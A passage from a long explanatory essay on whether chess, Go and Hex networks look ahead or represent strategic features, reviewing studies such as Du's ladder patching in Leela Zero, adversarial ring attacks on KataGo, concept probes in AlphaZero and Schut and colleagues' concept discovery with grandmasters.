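In 2023, Haoxing Du, then an intern at the research organisation Redwood Research, studied how Leela Zero judges ladders. Leela Zero is an open-source Go program, separate from the chess program Leela. Its largest network has 47 million parameters in 40 blocks of two layers each. The input includes the stones on the board over the last eight turns and whose turn it is, but no information about ladders. Du tested the network without its tree search.

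Du generated 50 pairs of boards on which Black was attacking and could continue a ladder. The two boards in each pair differed in whether a White stone, called a ladder breaker, stood in the ladder's path. The network gave the ladder move an average probability of 39.7 per cent without the breaker and 3.4 per cent with it. These averages are geometric means, calculated from mean log probabilities of −0.925 and −3.375.

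After each block, the network holds 256 numbers for every point on the board. Each of the 256 forms a channel, a grid of 361 numbers covering the 19-by-19 board. Du ran the network on the board without a breaker, patched in some activations from the board with one, and calculated how much of the difference this accounted for:

effect = (L_patched − L_without) / (L_with − L_without)

where L is the log probability of the ladder move. Patching channel 118 in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9 per cent. That lowers the log probability by 0.799 × 2.45, or about 1.96, which takes the move from 39.7 per cent to roughly 5.6. The runner-up, channel 244, had an effect of 15.7 per cent, enough to lower the move only to about 27. The patch to channel 118 replaced 1,805 numbers, out of about 3.7 million that the blocks produce for each position.

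### How fast the information can travel

Leela Zero is a convolutional network, which limits how early this signal can form. In a convolution, each point's new activations depend only on the old activations at that point and the eight points around it. Information can therefore move at most one point in any direction per convolution, or two points per block, since each block contains two convolutions.

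In one of Du's examples, the ladder breaker was too far away to affect the activations at the ladder move until about the fourth block. By the fifth, channel 118 differed sharply between the two boards. The network had determined whether the ladder worked almost as soon as information about the breaker could reach that move, with 35 blocks remaining.

A ladder advances one row and one column every four plies, because the defender extends once in each direction and the attacker answers each time. A breaker eight points away along the diagonal would therefore stop the ladder after about 32 plies. Four blocks contain only eight convolutions, so a network that placed the stones in order, one per convolution, would have placed only eight of the roughly 32 stones by the end of the fourth block.

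To simulate the ladder quickly enough, each convolution would have to process four plies at once, which is hard to distinguish from checking whether the next point on the diagonal is clear. The network may well do something like this, passing a signal from the ladder breaker back along the diagonal one point at a time. That procedure would be step-by-step, but it would scan the stones already on the board rather than simulate future moves.

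Du's other results also favour the view that the network recognises a geometric relation rather than playing the ladder out. When Du moved one of the Black stones so that there was no longer a ladder, the network's move probabilities changed completely, but channel 118 looked almost the same. Since the altered board had no ladder to play out, the channel seems to register a White stone in a certain direction whether or not a ladder is heading for it.

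The network also judged ladders much worse when the part already on the board was shorter or longer than usual, so Du used only two starting lengths. Du attributes the trouble with long ladders to their rarity in the training games, since players rarely play ladders out. A ladder that has already run some way should be easier for someone reading move by move, because less of it remains, so the network's skill seems tied to familiar shapes.

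Channel 118 handles only ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. The other three directions appear to have similar early channels. This specialization is weaker evidence about the network's method, because a convolutional network isn't built to treat rotated boards as equivalent and would have to learn any procedure four times.

Jenner and colleagues had a stronger case for look-ahead in chess, because h4 was an empty square that mattered for a later move, whereas the important point in Du's boards already holds a stone. Du did not test whether Leela Zero represents any particular future move, such as where the twentieth stone of the ladder would go.

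Much of the computation also remains unexplained. Du identified 154 channels across the first four blocks that help form channel 118, but together they reproduced only about 40 per cent of its effect. After the fifth block, the information spreads through many parts of the network. Du did not study how the network recognises that a ladder has started, and the breakers in the study were all single stones. In real games, a breaker can be a complicated arrangement of stones that helps the defender only indirectly.

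### Learning to read ladders

Before Du's study, xela had tested seven Leela Zero networks from different stages of the project on two positions. White could start a ladder in both, but the ladder worked in only one. The table gives the probability each network assigned to starting the ladder, and whether the program still chose to start the ladder that failed after 2,000 rounds of tree search.

| Blocks | Working ladder | Broken ladder | Starts the broken ladder after search? |
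|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (earlier) | 28% | 29% | No |
| 5 (later) | 54% | 57% | No |
| 6 | 53% | 54% | No |
| 10 | 50% | 47% | Yes |
| 15 | 88% | 93% | Yes |
| 20 | 78% | 82% | Yes |
| 40 | 97% | 3% | No |

The first six networks rated the move almost the same whether or not the ladder worked. Only the 40-block network distinguished the positions before searching. How far information can travel through a network can't be the whole explanation, since it can cross the entire board in ten blocks. The larger networks had also trained for longer, so the test doesn't show whether size or longer training made the difference.

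The middle networks did worse with search than the small ones because their probabilities steered the search away from the refutation. The 10-block network used 1,852 of its 2,000 search rounds on the ladder move, but only 34 of those on the defender's attempt to run. Its search followed the ladder partway, stopped before the breaker, and put White's winning chances at 79 per cent. The second 5-block network was less confident. Its search followed the ladder to the end, and it chose a different move.

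Two positions are weak evidence that the 40-block network can recognize ladders without search. Another user, Uberdude, pointed out that it might have learned only that black stones in the top right are bad for a ladder heading there, and suggested moving them one point at a time until they no longer broke the ladder. A third user, ez4u, then found a failure in a slightly later network. After White had started the working ladder, ez4u added a Black stone in its path, and the network answered that stone locally without repairing the ladder. After 1.3 million rounds, the search had tried Black's escape only three times.

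Tian, Ma and colleagues at Facebook had already found the same weakness in their reimplementation of AlphaZero, which used a 20-block network (*ELF OpenGo*, 2019). An early version won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. The researchers collected 100 ladder positions from games the program had played online, and tested the main network on them throughout its training on about 20 million self-play games. The rate of mistakes generally fell while the size of the training adjustments stayed constant, rose when the researchers reduced that size, and then fell again. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 rounds per move helped, but the program still made mistakes late in training.

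Facebook AI (2019) contrasted this with human players, who commonly look 30 or more moves ahead. Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are poorly suited to ladders and memorise particular situations. Du's results suggest that a larger network can learn something more general. One channel worked for ladders and breakers in varying places, although it still depended on direction and familiar lengths.

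An ordinary program can read a ladder easily because it only needs to follow one line of play. KataGo, a later open-source Go program, therefore finds ladders with ordinary code and gives the results to its network as input. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) lists four ladder grids among the inputs. Three mark the stones that a ladder can capture now, or could have captured one or two turns ago, and the fourth marks moves that catch the opponent in a ladder. Without its Go-specific inputs and two minor rules about passing, KataGo needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength, but Wu did not test the ladder grids separately. Because the network receives this ladder information, KataGo's good handling of ladders is not evidence that its network looks ahead, which is one reason Du chose Leela Zero.

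### Groups that form a ring

KataGo has a different weakness that involves far fewer plies. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat it. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 rounds per move, which is enough for KataGo to play well above the level of the best humans. It won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time.

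KataGo usually put its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of these games, and often revised it only one move before losing the ring. The number of plies is evidently a poor measure of difficulty for these networks. A 40-block network can correctly judge a long ladder, which depends on something dozens of plies away, in its first few blocks, but in these games the network misjudges a capture that is about to happen.

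Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by one stone, which determined whether the ring was complete. A few channels in layer 26 differed clearly, but earlier layers showed no comparable difference. One hypothesis is that the network estimates a group's safety by passing partial counts, perhaps of its liberties or of the enclosed points that protect it, from stone to stone. In a ring, a count could travel all the way round and include the same points again, so the network would overestimate the group's safety. Nobody has yet traced this mechanism in the network.

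Go programs misjudge rings even when their networks can connect distant parts of the board, so limited reach is not the cause. KataGo has layers that pool information from the whole board, which Wu added because each convolution covers only a small area. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to play Go, and it also misjudged rings, although attention can link any two parts of the board directly. They think self-play is a more likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exposes its mistaken way of judging groups.

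Extra training on rings has helped only partly. KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from ring positions, and the original adversary almost stopped winning. But after the adversary was trained further, it won 47 per cent of its games against an updated KataGo using 4,096 rounds of search. This suggests that the network had not learned a general way to follow a group around the board, since a slightly different version of the same trick still worked so well.

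### Go research since 2023

Nobody appears to have published a Go counterpart to the chess look-ahead experiments. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies of look-ahead or planning in chess and the puzzle game Sokoban in their survey of related work. The only Go study they cite is Du's, and they cite it only for its use of a logit lens.

The closest recent study is about life-and-death problems, in which a player must save or kill a group in one area of the board. In 2026, Yang, Meng and Wen trained a language-model-style transformer to predict moves in such problems without giving it the rules. Using probes, they found information about liberties, enclosed points and the status of groups, and they altered the model's activations to see whether its predictions changed. But all three are properties of the current position, and they report no probe for later moves in their summary.

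Ladders would suit a study of that kind because they have only one line of play, so the researcher knows where every stone will land. Finding the twentieth stone with a probe would not be enough, since the probe could work out the location from the direction of the staircase. The researcher would also have to change the network's representation of that future stone, leave the breaker unchanged, and see whether this changed the network's decision to start the ladder.

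## Do networks represent pawn structure, king safety and other long-term features?

There is fairly good evidence that networks represent king safety and a few other lasting features, but much less for pawn structure. Researchers have used probes to look for such features in chess, Go and Hex networks. Many strategic features of a chess position are visible without looking ahead, such as a c6 square that no pawn defends or a king that has lost the pawns in front of it. Leela Zero's network similarly evaluates a ladder from stones already on the board. Representing strategic features should help a network forecast the result of a game because of what they tend to lead to much later.

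### What probes can read in AlphaZero

For *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained AlphaZero's chess network for a million steps and saved copies along the way. They trained probes on all 20 layers of each copy to find which concepts the network represents, in which layers, and from what point in training. AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, so it could not have picked up human concepts by imitation.

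The researchers took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that evaluates positions with formulas programmers wrote by hand, and programmed another 116 themselves. Stockfish's king-safety score depends on which enemy pieces attack the squares around the king and how well pawns shelter it. Its pawn score depends on features such as isolated, doubled and backward pawns. (A backward pawn has fallen behind its neighbours, so no other pawn can defend it.) Its threats score covers features such as undefended pieces.

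Each probe predicts a concept from a weighted sum of a layer's 16,384 activations, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. For numerical concepts, the researchers trained it on 100,000 positions from human games, tested it on 30,000 others, and measured its success by

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value of the concept in a position, g is the probe's prediction, and c̄ is the average value over the test positions. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores 0.

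A probe predicted Stockfish's total evaluation from the network's activations surprisingly well, with an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer on after 64,000 training steps. By itself, this is weak evidence that the network represents strategic features, because the total includes material and immediate threats. In all 12 extreme errors where the probe overrated White's position, White could capture Black's queen.

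The paper plots the scores for king safety, pawns and threats without giving exact numbers, but the patterns differ clearly. The scores for king safety and threats rose sharply at around 32,000 steps. Threats remained relatively hard to read, and in well-trained copies their score peaked in an early layer and then dropped. Specific threats, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen or faces mate in one, were easier to read. The network may use general information about threats in early layers and then discard it, or later layers may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

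In the 2021 preprint of their paper, McGrath and colleagues report that a disproportionate number of the concepts their probes read poorly concerned pawns. One was the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a player's only bishop, which chess players care about because such pawns get in the bishop's way. The researchers suggest that the penalty on the probe's weights may be the reason, since a board usually has more pawns than other pieces and a probe with few weights can't cover them all. The bishop pair (having both bishops), another lasting feature, was easier to find. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), the plots show it most clearly very late in training, in the middle to late layers.

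These results don't show whether AlphaZero's network represents the weakness of Black's c6 pawn after a minority attack. The researchers' own pawn concepts include isolated, doubled and passed pawns, and the number of separate groups a player's pawns form, which the attack typically raises from two to three for Black. None of them identifies a backward pawn, which the study covers only as one component of Stockfish's pawn score.

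### King safety in the evaluation and in the games

To see whether such concepts bear on the network's output, McGrath and colleagues tried to reproduce the value head's forecast from Stockfish's scores alone:

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

Here c is a list of six scores (material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, space and threats), w holds a weight for each, b is a constant, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. The six scores do not include Stockfish's pawn score. Dividing each score by its standard deviation made the weights comparable. Material and space had measurable weights by 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility had none until after 8,000 steps, and their weights grew substantially only from 32,000 onwards. The network's forecast therefore came to vary with king safety, but this correlation can't show that the network uses king safety to calculate its forecast.

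Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, reached a similar view by studying 100 games between each pair of successive copies before he saw any of the measurements. The copy from 64,000 steps beat the one from 32,000 by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws. Kramnik thought the main difference was the later copy's understanding of king safety in imbalanced positions. The earlier copy underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices, and overestimated its own attacks. By 128,000 steps, the program was even better at judging which attacks would succeed, and it sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended, and won with the extra material. Kramnik saw less improvement over that stretch in positional and endgame play.

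King safety is partly strategic, because an exposed king can be a liability for the rest of the game, and partly tactical, because whether a particular attack breaks through usually depends on exact moves. Kramnik's observations would fit a network that had learned to recognise exposed kings, got better at the tactics around them, or both.

Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero acquired tactical skill before positional skill. The preprint describes a test of this using ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, with 100 games from each. The copy trained for 64,000 steps outperformed the 32,000-step copy by 365 rating points from the sharp openings and 343 from the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, the gains were 152 points from the sharp openings and 123 from the quiet ones. McGrath and colleagues call the evidence circumstantial. Quiet openings also produced more draws,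 which makes any difference in strength look smaller.

They suggest that positional play develops later because it requires foreseeing the game many plies ahead, which the program can do only after it has learned to discard bad moves and search more deeply. Human players don't seem to need that depth. De Groot's grandmasters calculated hardly further than his weaker players but still chose better moves, so AlphaZero's positional skill may also come more from better evaluation than from deeper search.

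### What "long-term" means in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board with a chain. Lovering, Forde and colleagues studied an AlphaZero-type program for the 9-by-9 board in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) and directly compared short-term with long-term concepts.

Lovering and colleagues used nine patterns that Hex players learn. The simplest is the bridge, in which two stones of one colour are separated by two empty cells, either of which would connect them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other, so the stones are effectively connected. They call a concept short-term if using it is enough to win the game. A bridge is therefore short-term when it forms the last gap in a chain across the board, but long-term when it sits in the middle of the board with no chain leading to the sides.

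For each concept, they generated 2,500 boards, about 2,000 for training the probes and 500 for testing. They placed the pattern on an empty board and added random enemy stones. In the negative examples, they scattered the pattern's own stones at random. For the short-term version, they connected the pattern to the sides of the board.

As a control, they shuffled the cells of every board according to one fixed rule, which preserves all the information but destroys the geometry that matters in Hex. They trained a second set of probes on the network's activations for the shuffled boards and subtracted their accuracy from that of the original probes. The difference, known as selectivity, was high for short-term concepts and slightly lower for long-term ones.

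Probes detect long-term concepts best in the middle layers and short-term concepts best in the last ones. Lovering and colleagues suggested two explanations, which could both be true, but tested neither. Short-term concepts may require information from more of the board, and therefore more layers to gather it. They may also appear near the output because the network uses them directly to choose a move. The chess results fit this pattern only loosely, because AlphaZero's network represents check most clearly in higher layers but general threats most clearly in early ones.

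The paper's abstract links the middle layers to "long-term planning", which claims more than the experiment can support. A bridge is a local trick involving one move and one reply, and only the surrounding stones make it short-term or long-term. A bridge in the middle of the board resembles a strategic asset because its benefit comes later and doesn't depend on one exact sequence, but a chess player would sooner compare it to a well-defended piece than to a minority attack. The boards were also partly random, so there were no earlier moves in which a player could have been pursuing an aim.

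Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the program uses the concepts, building 100 boards for each one. In the tests of the seven helpful patterns, the program had to answer the opponent's move correctly or lose, and by the end of training it could use all seven. These positions were designed to be urgent, so they don't show whether the program uses a pattern that helps only many moves later.

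The other two concepts concern cells that nobody should fill, such as dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever takes them. The program still played useless moves in about 25 per cent of these tests. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), a study of language models that play Go, describes this as a network encoding information about irrelevant cells and playing there anyway. However, the probes detected these concepts less well than the others. The program's training also gives no reward for winning quickly, so a wasted move in a won game does not reduce the reward, and the program may have had no incentive to use the information.

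### Influence and territory in Go

Go players describe strategy in terms that are hard to reduce to rules, so Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) relied on human commentary in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*. They collected 9,524 full-size games with reviewers' comments, picked the 30 most common Go terms, and trained probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position used a given term. They tested both ELF OpenGo, Facebook's self-taught program, and a network that had learned by imitating 228,000 games.

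Each probe's score is how often it would rank a random position whose comment used the term above one whose comment didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. For ELF OpenGo, "moyo" (a large area that a player has loosely framed) scored 0.77, "influence" and "thickness" 0.74, "invasion" 0.72, and "territory" 0.66. "Pincer", a simple attacking pattern near a corner, scored 0.91.

These scores are hard to interpret. Reviewers mention territory much less often than it matters, so a low score may reflect the comments more than the network. High scores can mislead too. The ordinary word "opponents" scored 0.89, and "fuseki", which means the opening, scored 0.84. A probe might predict mentions of influence partly by recognising that the game is still early.

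In Go, patterns defined by rule, such as walls and eyes, were easiest to read from early layers, while the reviewers' terms were easiest to read from later ones. In Hex, long-term concepts peaked in earlier layers than short-term ones. The two studies define their concepts too differently to establish where networks represent strategic features.

The evidence that KataGo represents expected territory is clearer, because its developer added an output that predicts which player will own each point at the end of the game and trained it on finished games. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo have no such output. Estimating territory would help their value heads predict the winner, but the score of 0.66 is only weak evidence that they do this.

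Even KataGo's forecast isn't a plan. A forecast that White will own the lower right doesn't specify how White should get that area, or whether White should give it up for something better. It may concern an area where nobody will play for another fifty moves, but it could simply reflect how such positions usually end.

### Newer work on chess transformers

Several studies since 2025 have looked for human concepts in chess transformers. *Chessformer* (2026) describes individual features in Maia-3, a network that predicts human moves. One responds to an enemy pawn that shelters the king in the corner, another to the player's own vulnerable king, and a third to a square from which a piece could block an enemy pawn. Several other features had no clear interpretation.

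There is also some causal evidence about king safety. In the position where the newer Leela network ranked a pawn capture above mate in one, Lin and colleagues found that removing a single feature, which detects White's g2 pawn, had much the same effect as removing the pawn. They think the network rates the capture as too dangerous for White's king once the pawn is gone. Their interpretation covers only one position, but Sandmann and colleagues also found that later layers of Leela's network give increasing weight to moves that keep the player's own king safe.

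Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, came closest to probing for the minority attack. They probed a 270-million-parameter transformer for six strategic themes, including knight outposts and the advance of the a-, b- and c-pawns. Their best probe identified the pawn advance with 83 per cent accuracy and outposts with 84 per cent. On Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, the same probes' accuracy fell to 77 and 72 per cent respectively. Accuracy also fell in deeper layers of the network, from as much as 85 per cent in early layers to between 50 and 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18.

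Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers diverge from human concepts, though those layers may only store the information differently. The result for pawn advances is also hard to interpret because the network's input included the move it had chosen, so a probe could do well just by detecting that the move pushed one of those pawns. Detecting the push would not show that the network represents a longer plan, since a single push of the b-pawn may start a minority attack or only gain some space.

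In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) showed that a network can represent a feature without acting on it. They studied Maia-2, which takes a player's rating as an input and predicts the move someone of that strength would make. Probes for 172 concepts were about 96 per cent accurate on average, and the rating made almost no difference to their accuracy.

The moves, however, changed a great deal. Jiao and colleagues selected positions in which Maia-2 blundered at the lowest rating and found the best move at higher ones. In the lowest rating band, it chose the best move only 14.4 per cent of the time. Retraining only the output layer, separately for each concept, raised this to 82.8 per cent, so the earlier layers already contained most of the information needed.

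Most of these 172 concepts are tactical, including 128 that record whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. None of the 172 describes a weak pawn structure. Jiao and colleagues leave multi-move planning and long-term positional judgement to future work.

### A weak pawn and a plan to attack it

Suppose a probe could identify a weak c-pawn perfectly. Before White begins the minority attack, Black's b-pawn still defends c6, so the probe would correctly detect no weakness. Ten plies later, it would detect one. Neither result would explain why White pushed the b-pawn. The network might have represented the aim of creating a weakness on c6, or it might equally have learned that pushing the b-pawn tends to win games in this structure, without representing the purpose of the push.

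Once Black's c6 pawn is weak, White can choose between several plans. White can pile up rooks against the pawn, or leave it alone for a while and attack the king, because Black's pieces are busy defending c6. Black also needs to know about the weakness to defend it. A network could represent the weak pawn identically in all these cases, but a representation of White's intention would have to differ between them.

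To have an intention, the network would also need to represent the weak pawn at the start of the attack, before the weakness exists, and its choice of preparatory moves would need to depend on that representation. If Black captured on b5 and left d5 weak instead, the aim would have to carry over to the new target. Almost all the concepts in these studies are functions of a single position, so even a perfect score on every one of them could not show whether the network has such an aim. Testing for that requires concepts defined over a sequence of positions.

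## Can a plan be found in concepts that span several moves?

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) comes closest to finding a strategic plan in a chess network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it passed over. They wanted to extract chess ideas that people did not yet have and teach them to grandmasters. Their main examples begin with quiet moves and take more than ten plies to play out, so they resemble the minority attack more than a mating combination. They later published a journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

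### A sequence with a reason behind it

Schut and colleagues define a plan as "a deliberate sequence of actions optimizing for one or more relevant concepts". "Deliberate" here means that there is a reason behind the sequence. A concept is a unit of knowledge that helps with some task, and they assume that the network represents it as a direction in its activations. Every plan is ultimately meant to improve the result of the game, but they expect plans in similar positions to share intermediate goals, such as controlling more of the board, and therefore concepts.

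A chess player would require more of a plan than this definition does. Seirawan's plan against Tal was a goal he kept even as Tal's replies changed several times, whereas a sequence of actions already includes specific replies. The three-ply knight sacrifice would also count as a plan under this definition, since it is deliberate and serves an attack on the king.

### Finding a concept in lines of play

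Schut and colleagues wanted complicated ideas, so they took two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, and collected positions from its games in which the two policy heads preferred different moves (3,974 positions, according to the preprint). They ran the tree search on each position and took two lines from the tree, each 5 or 10 plies long. One was the line the search had chosen, and the other had a lower value or fewer visits. The choice between two nearly equal lines might have been arbitrary, so they required a gap of 0.20 in value, 10 per cent in visits, or both.

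Next they gave the network each position along both lines and recorded its activations. They looked for a vector v, a list with one weight for each activation in a layer, that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every t ≤ T

Here z_t⁺ is the list of activations after t plies of the chosen line, z_t⁻ is the same for the inferior line, and T is the length of the lines. The product v · z is the concept's score in a position. If v measures how active White's pieces are, for example, the inequality requires them to be at least as active in the chosen line as in the inferior one after every ply. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushes most of the weights to zero, which keeps the concept simple. A vector of zeros would satisfy every inequality as written, so the calculation has to require some margin between the two lines' scores. The problem is convex,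 so standard methods can reliably find its best solution.

For plans meant to prevent something, the researchers reverse the inequality so that the concept's score stays lower in the chosen line. If a concept matters only to the side carrying out the plan, they compare every second ply. They also add inferior lines that branch off from the chosen line after one ply, two plies, and so on, to rule out vectors that fit a single comparison by accident.

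Even so, the inequalities constrain v only weakly. Ten plies with one inferior line from each branching point give only a few dozen inequalities, while v has 16,384 entries in the layers Schut and colleagues concentrated on. Some vector will almost always satisfy them, even if the two lines differ only in ways peculiar to one game. A vector is therefore evidence of a concept only if it also proves useful in other positions.

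### Testing the vectors on another network

The researchers tested whether a concept was useful mainly by trying to teach it to a weaker network. For each vector, they searched for other positions in which the same inequalities held between the chosen line and an inferior one, and called these the concept's prototypes. The student was an earlier copy of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final network in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They trained it to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

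After 50 rounds of training on a small set of the prototypes that passed, a student matched the final network's moves about as often as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of AlphaZero's ordinary self-play training. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. But the students trained on prototypes also did better when both groups were tested on random positions. The prototypes may therefore be good training examples in general, perhaps because they are difficult, and only part of the improvement is evidence for a particular concept.

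The training also covers only the first move. The student learns which move the stronger network favours in each starting position, and is then tested on whether it picks the stronger network's move in new positions. It could pass by learning when a queen retreat tends to be right, without representing anything about the moves that follow.

A second filter removed concepts that human play already contains. In layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, activations from AlphaZero's games vary in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters' games. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in each set of games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the closer match no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

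### The queen goes back to c1

In the best-known example, Black's king is poorly protected on f8, and White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack it. Most players would take on h5 with the rook, as did the grandmaster who saw the position in the study. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 and starts moving its pieces to the queenside, the half of the board farther from Black's king. This plan relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to organise a defence, but according to Schut and colleagues, it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

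The line in the preprint runs for fifteen plies, from the queen move on move 37 to a knight's arrival on b3 on move 44. No capture or mate at the end explains the queen's retreat, and a strong player would naturally describe it by its purpose. But Schut and colleagues supplied that description themselves after looking at the line. The concept's vector is an unnamed list of weights, and the best label they could offer was, roughly, dynamic manoeuvres that span the board.

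Two other puzzles belong to a single concept that one grandmaster partly learned. In one, the grandmaster chose the natural developing move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, lets Black attack it with a pawn move to h6, and then retreats to e3, reaching the same position except that Black's pawn is now on h6. Three moves later, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White is then better because the pawn move has left Black's king vulnerable; without that move, White would be lost. White creates a lasting weakness before having any way to exploit it, much as in a minority attack.

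In the other puzzle, White plays the queen to d2 on move 21 and pushes a pawn to b4 five moves later, even though White's king is behind it on b1. The full line is 23 plies long. The grandmaster, who had missed the idea, explained that the queen on d2 keeps a Black knight out of e4, protects f4, and will be better placed if White later pushes to b4. These purposes would still make sense if Black chose different moves. But they are the grandmaster's interpretation, and nobody has checked whether the network represents any of them.

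Schut and colleagues admit it isn't clear what the two puzzles have in common. A graph of statistical links between concepts connects this concept to Stockfish's measure of space and to recapturing. They assume that each plan comes from one concept, but acknowledge that a real plan may combine several, as the grandmaster's explanation suggests.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The four grandmasters rank in the top 0.004 per cent of internationally rated players. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase, and no two players had the same set. In the first phase, they tried to solve the puzzles unaided. In the second, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's lines, and in the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution was correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's. The researchers randomly assigned the puzzles to the first or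 third phase and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying the lines | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 of a puzzle per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The improvement is still unlikely to be pure chance, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported error suggests.

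Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had no comparison group of players who studied other AlphaZero lines between the two tests. The grandmasters might have learned only that the obvious move was usually wrong, and looked harder for strange ones. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level already search for hidden ideas routinely. They also did not restrict the puzzles to positions with one clearly best move, so a player could lose a point for a reasonable alternative.

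The preprint also describes an unsuccessful case, a concept involving gaining space and advancing pawns. AlphaZero's moves in it include pushing pawns to g4 and a4. Every grandmaster knows that pawn advances gain space, so the difficulty was presumably seeing that the idea applied in those positions. This fits the researchers' conjecture that AlphaZero differs from people less in its ideas than in the positions it connects them with.

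Even a large improvement in a well-controlled study would not show what AlphaZero's network represents, because the players saw complete lines in the second phase, and strong players can work out the purpose of a line from the moves alone. They could have done the same with lines from a program that had no neural network.

### In the network or in the tree search?

Schut and colleagues deliberately studied the network and the search together, which makes it hard to tell whether the network itself holds a plan. The search played out the moves, and the network then received the resulting positions one by one. Both lines start from the same position, with the same activations, so the inequality can't detect anything the network represents before the first move. It can only detect differences in later positions, when White has already carried out part of the plan. Once the queen is on c1 and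 the knight on b3, the network could represent White's pieces as being on the queenside without having planned to put them there.

A ten-ply line is long enough for a minority attack to leave Black with a weak pawn, and it extends three plies further than the faintest look-ahead signal in Leela. But its length also needs careful interpretation, because it measures how far the search's line extends and doesn't show that the network, given the first position, represents anything about the tenth.

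The teaching test is better evidence about the network, because the teacher's move probabilities came from its policy head without any search. The final network therefore favoured certain first moves in a single pass that its earlier copy did not. But the policy head is trained to reproduce the search's choices, so it could have learned these moves without the ideas behind them.

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, extended the approach to Leela and chose the lines without a full tree search. A formula combining the network's own outputs picked the moves. Poupart then paired the activations for the starting position with those for a later position, taken from either the better line or a worse one. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.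 Poupart's had 2,048 features, of which about 73 were active at a time, and divided them into common features c and differentiating features d by adding a penalty to its training:

‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The plus and minus signs mark the better and worse lines, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first term is small when the common features are the same for both lines. The second term is small when no differentiating feature is active in both lines. Features of the starting position should therefore end up in c, and features that distinguish the better line should end up in d.

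The differentiating features barely separated better lines from worse ones. A probe using them had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.566, compared with 0.537 for the common features and 0.578 for all the features together. Guessing would score about 0.5 if better and worse lines were equally frequent. One reason may be that the "better" lines were not reliably better, since in test matches even the best version of the formula played only about as well as the policy head alone.

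Poupart illustrates two features, chosen by hand, that seem to respond to the protection of pieces and to threats by a rook, neither of which is a strategic aim. Some other features respond only to positions from one line, and others mostly to a single square. A feature that has memorised one good line can help separate good lines from bad in the training data, but it can't represent a goal that a player might pursue in another game.

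### A goal or an evaluation?

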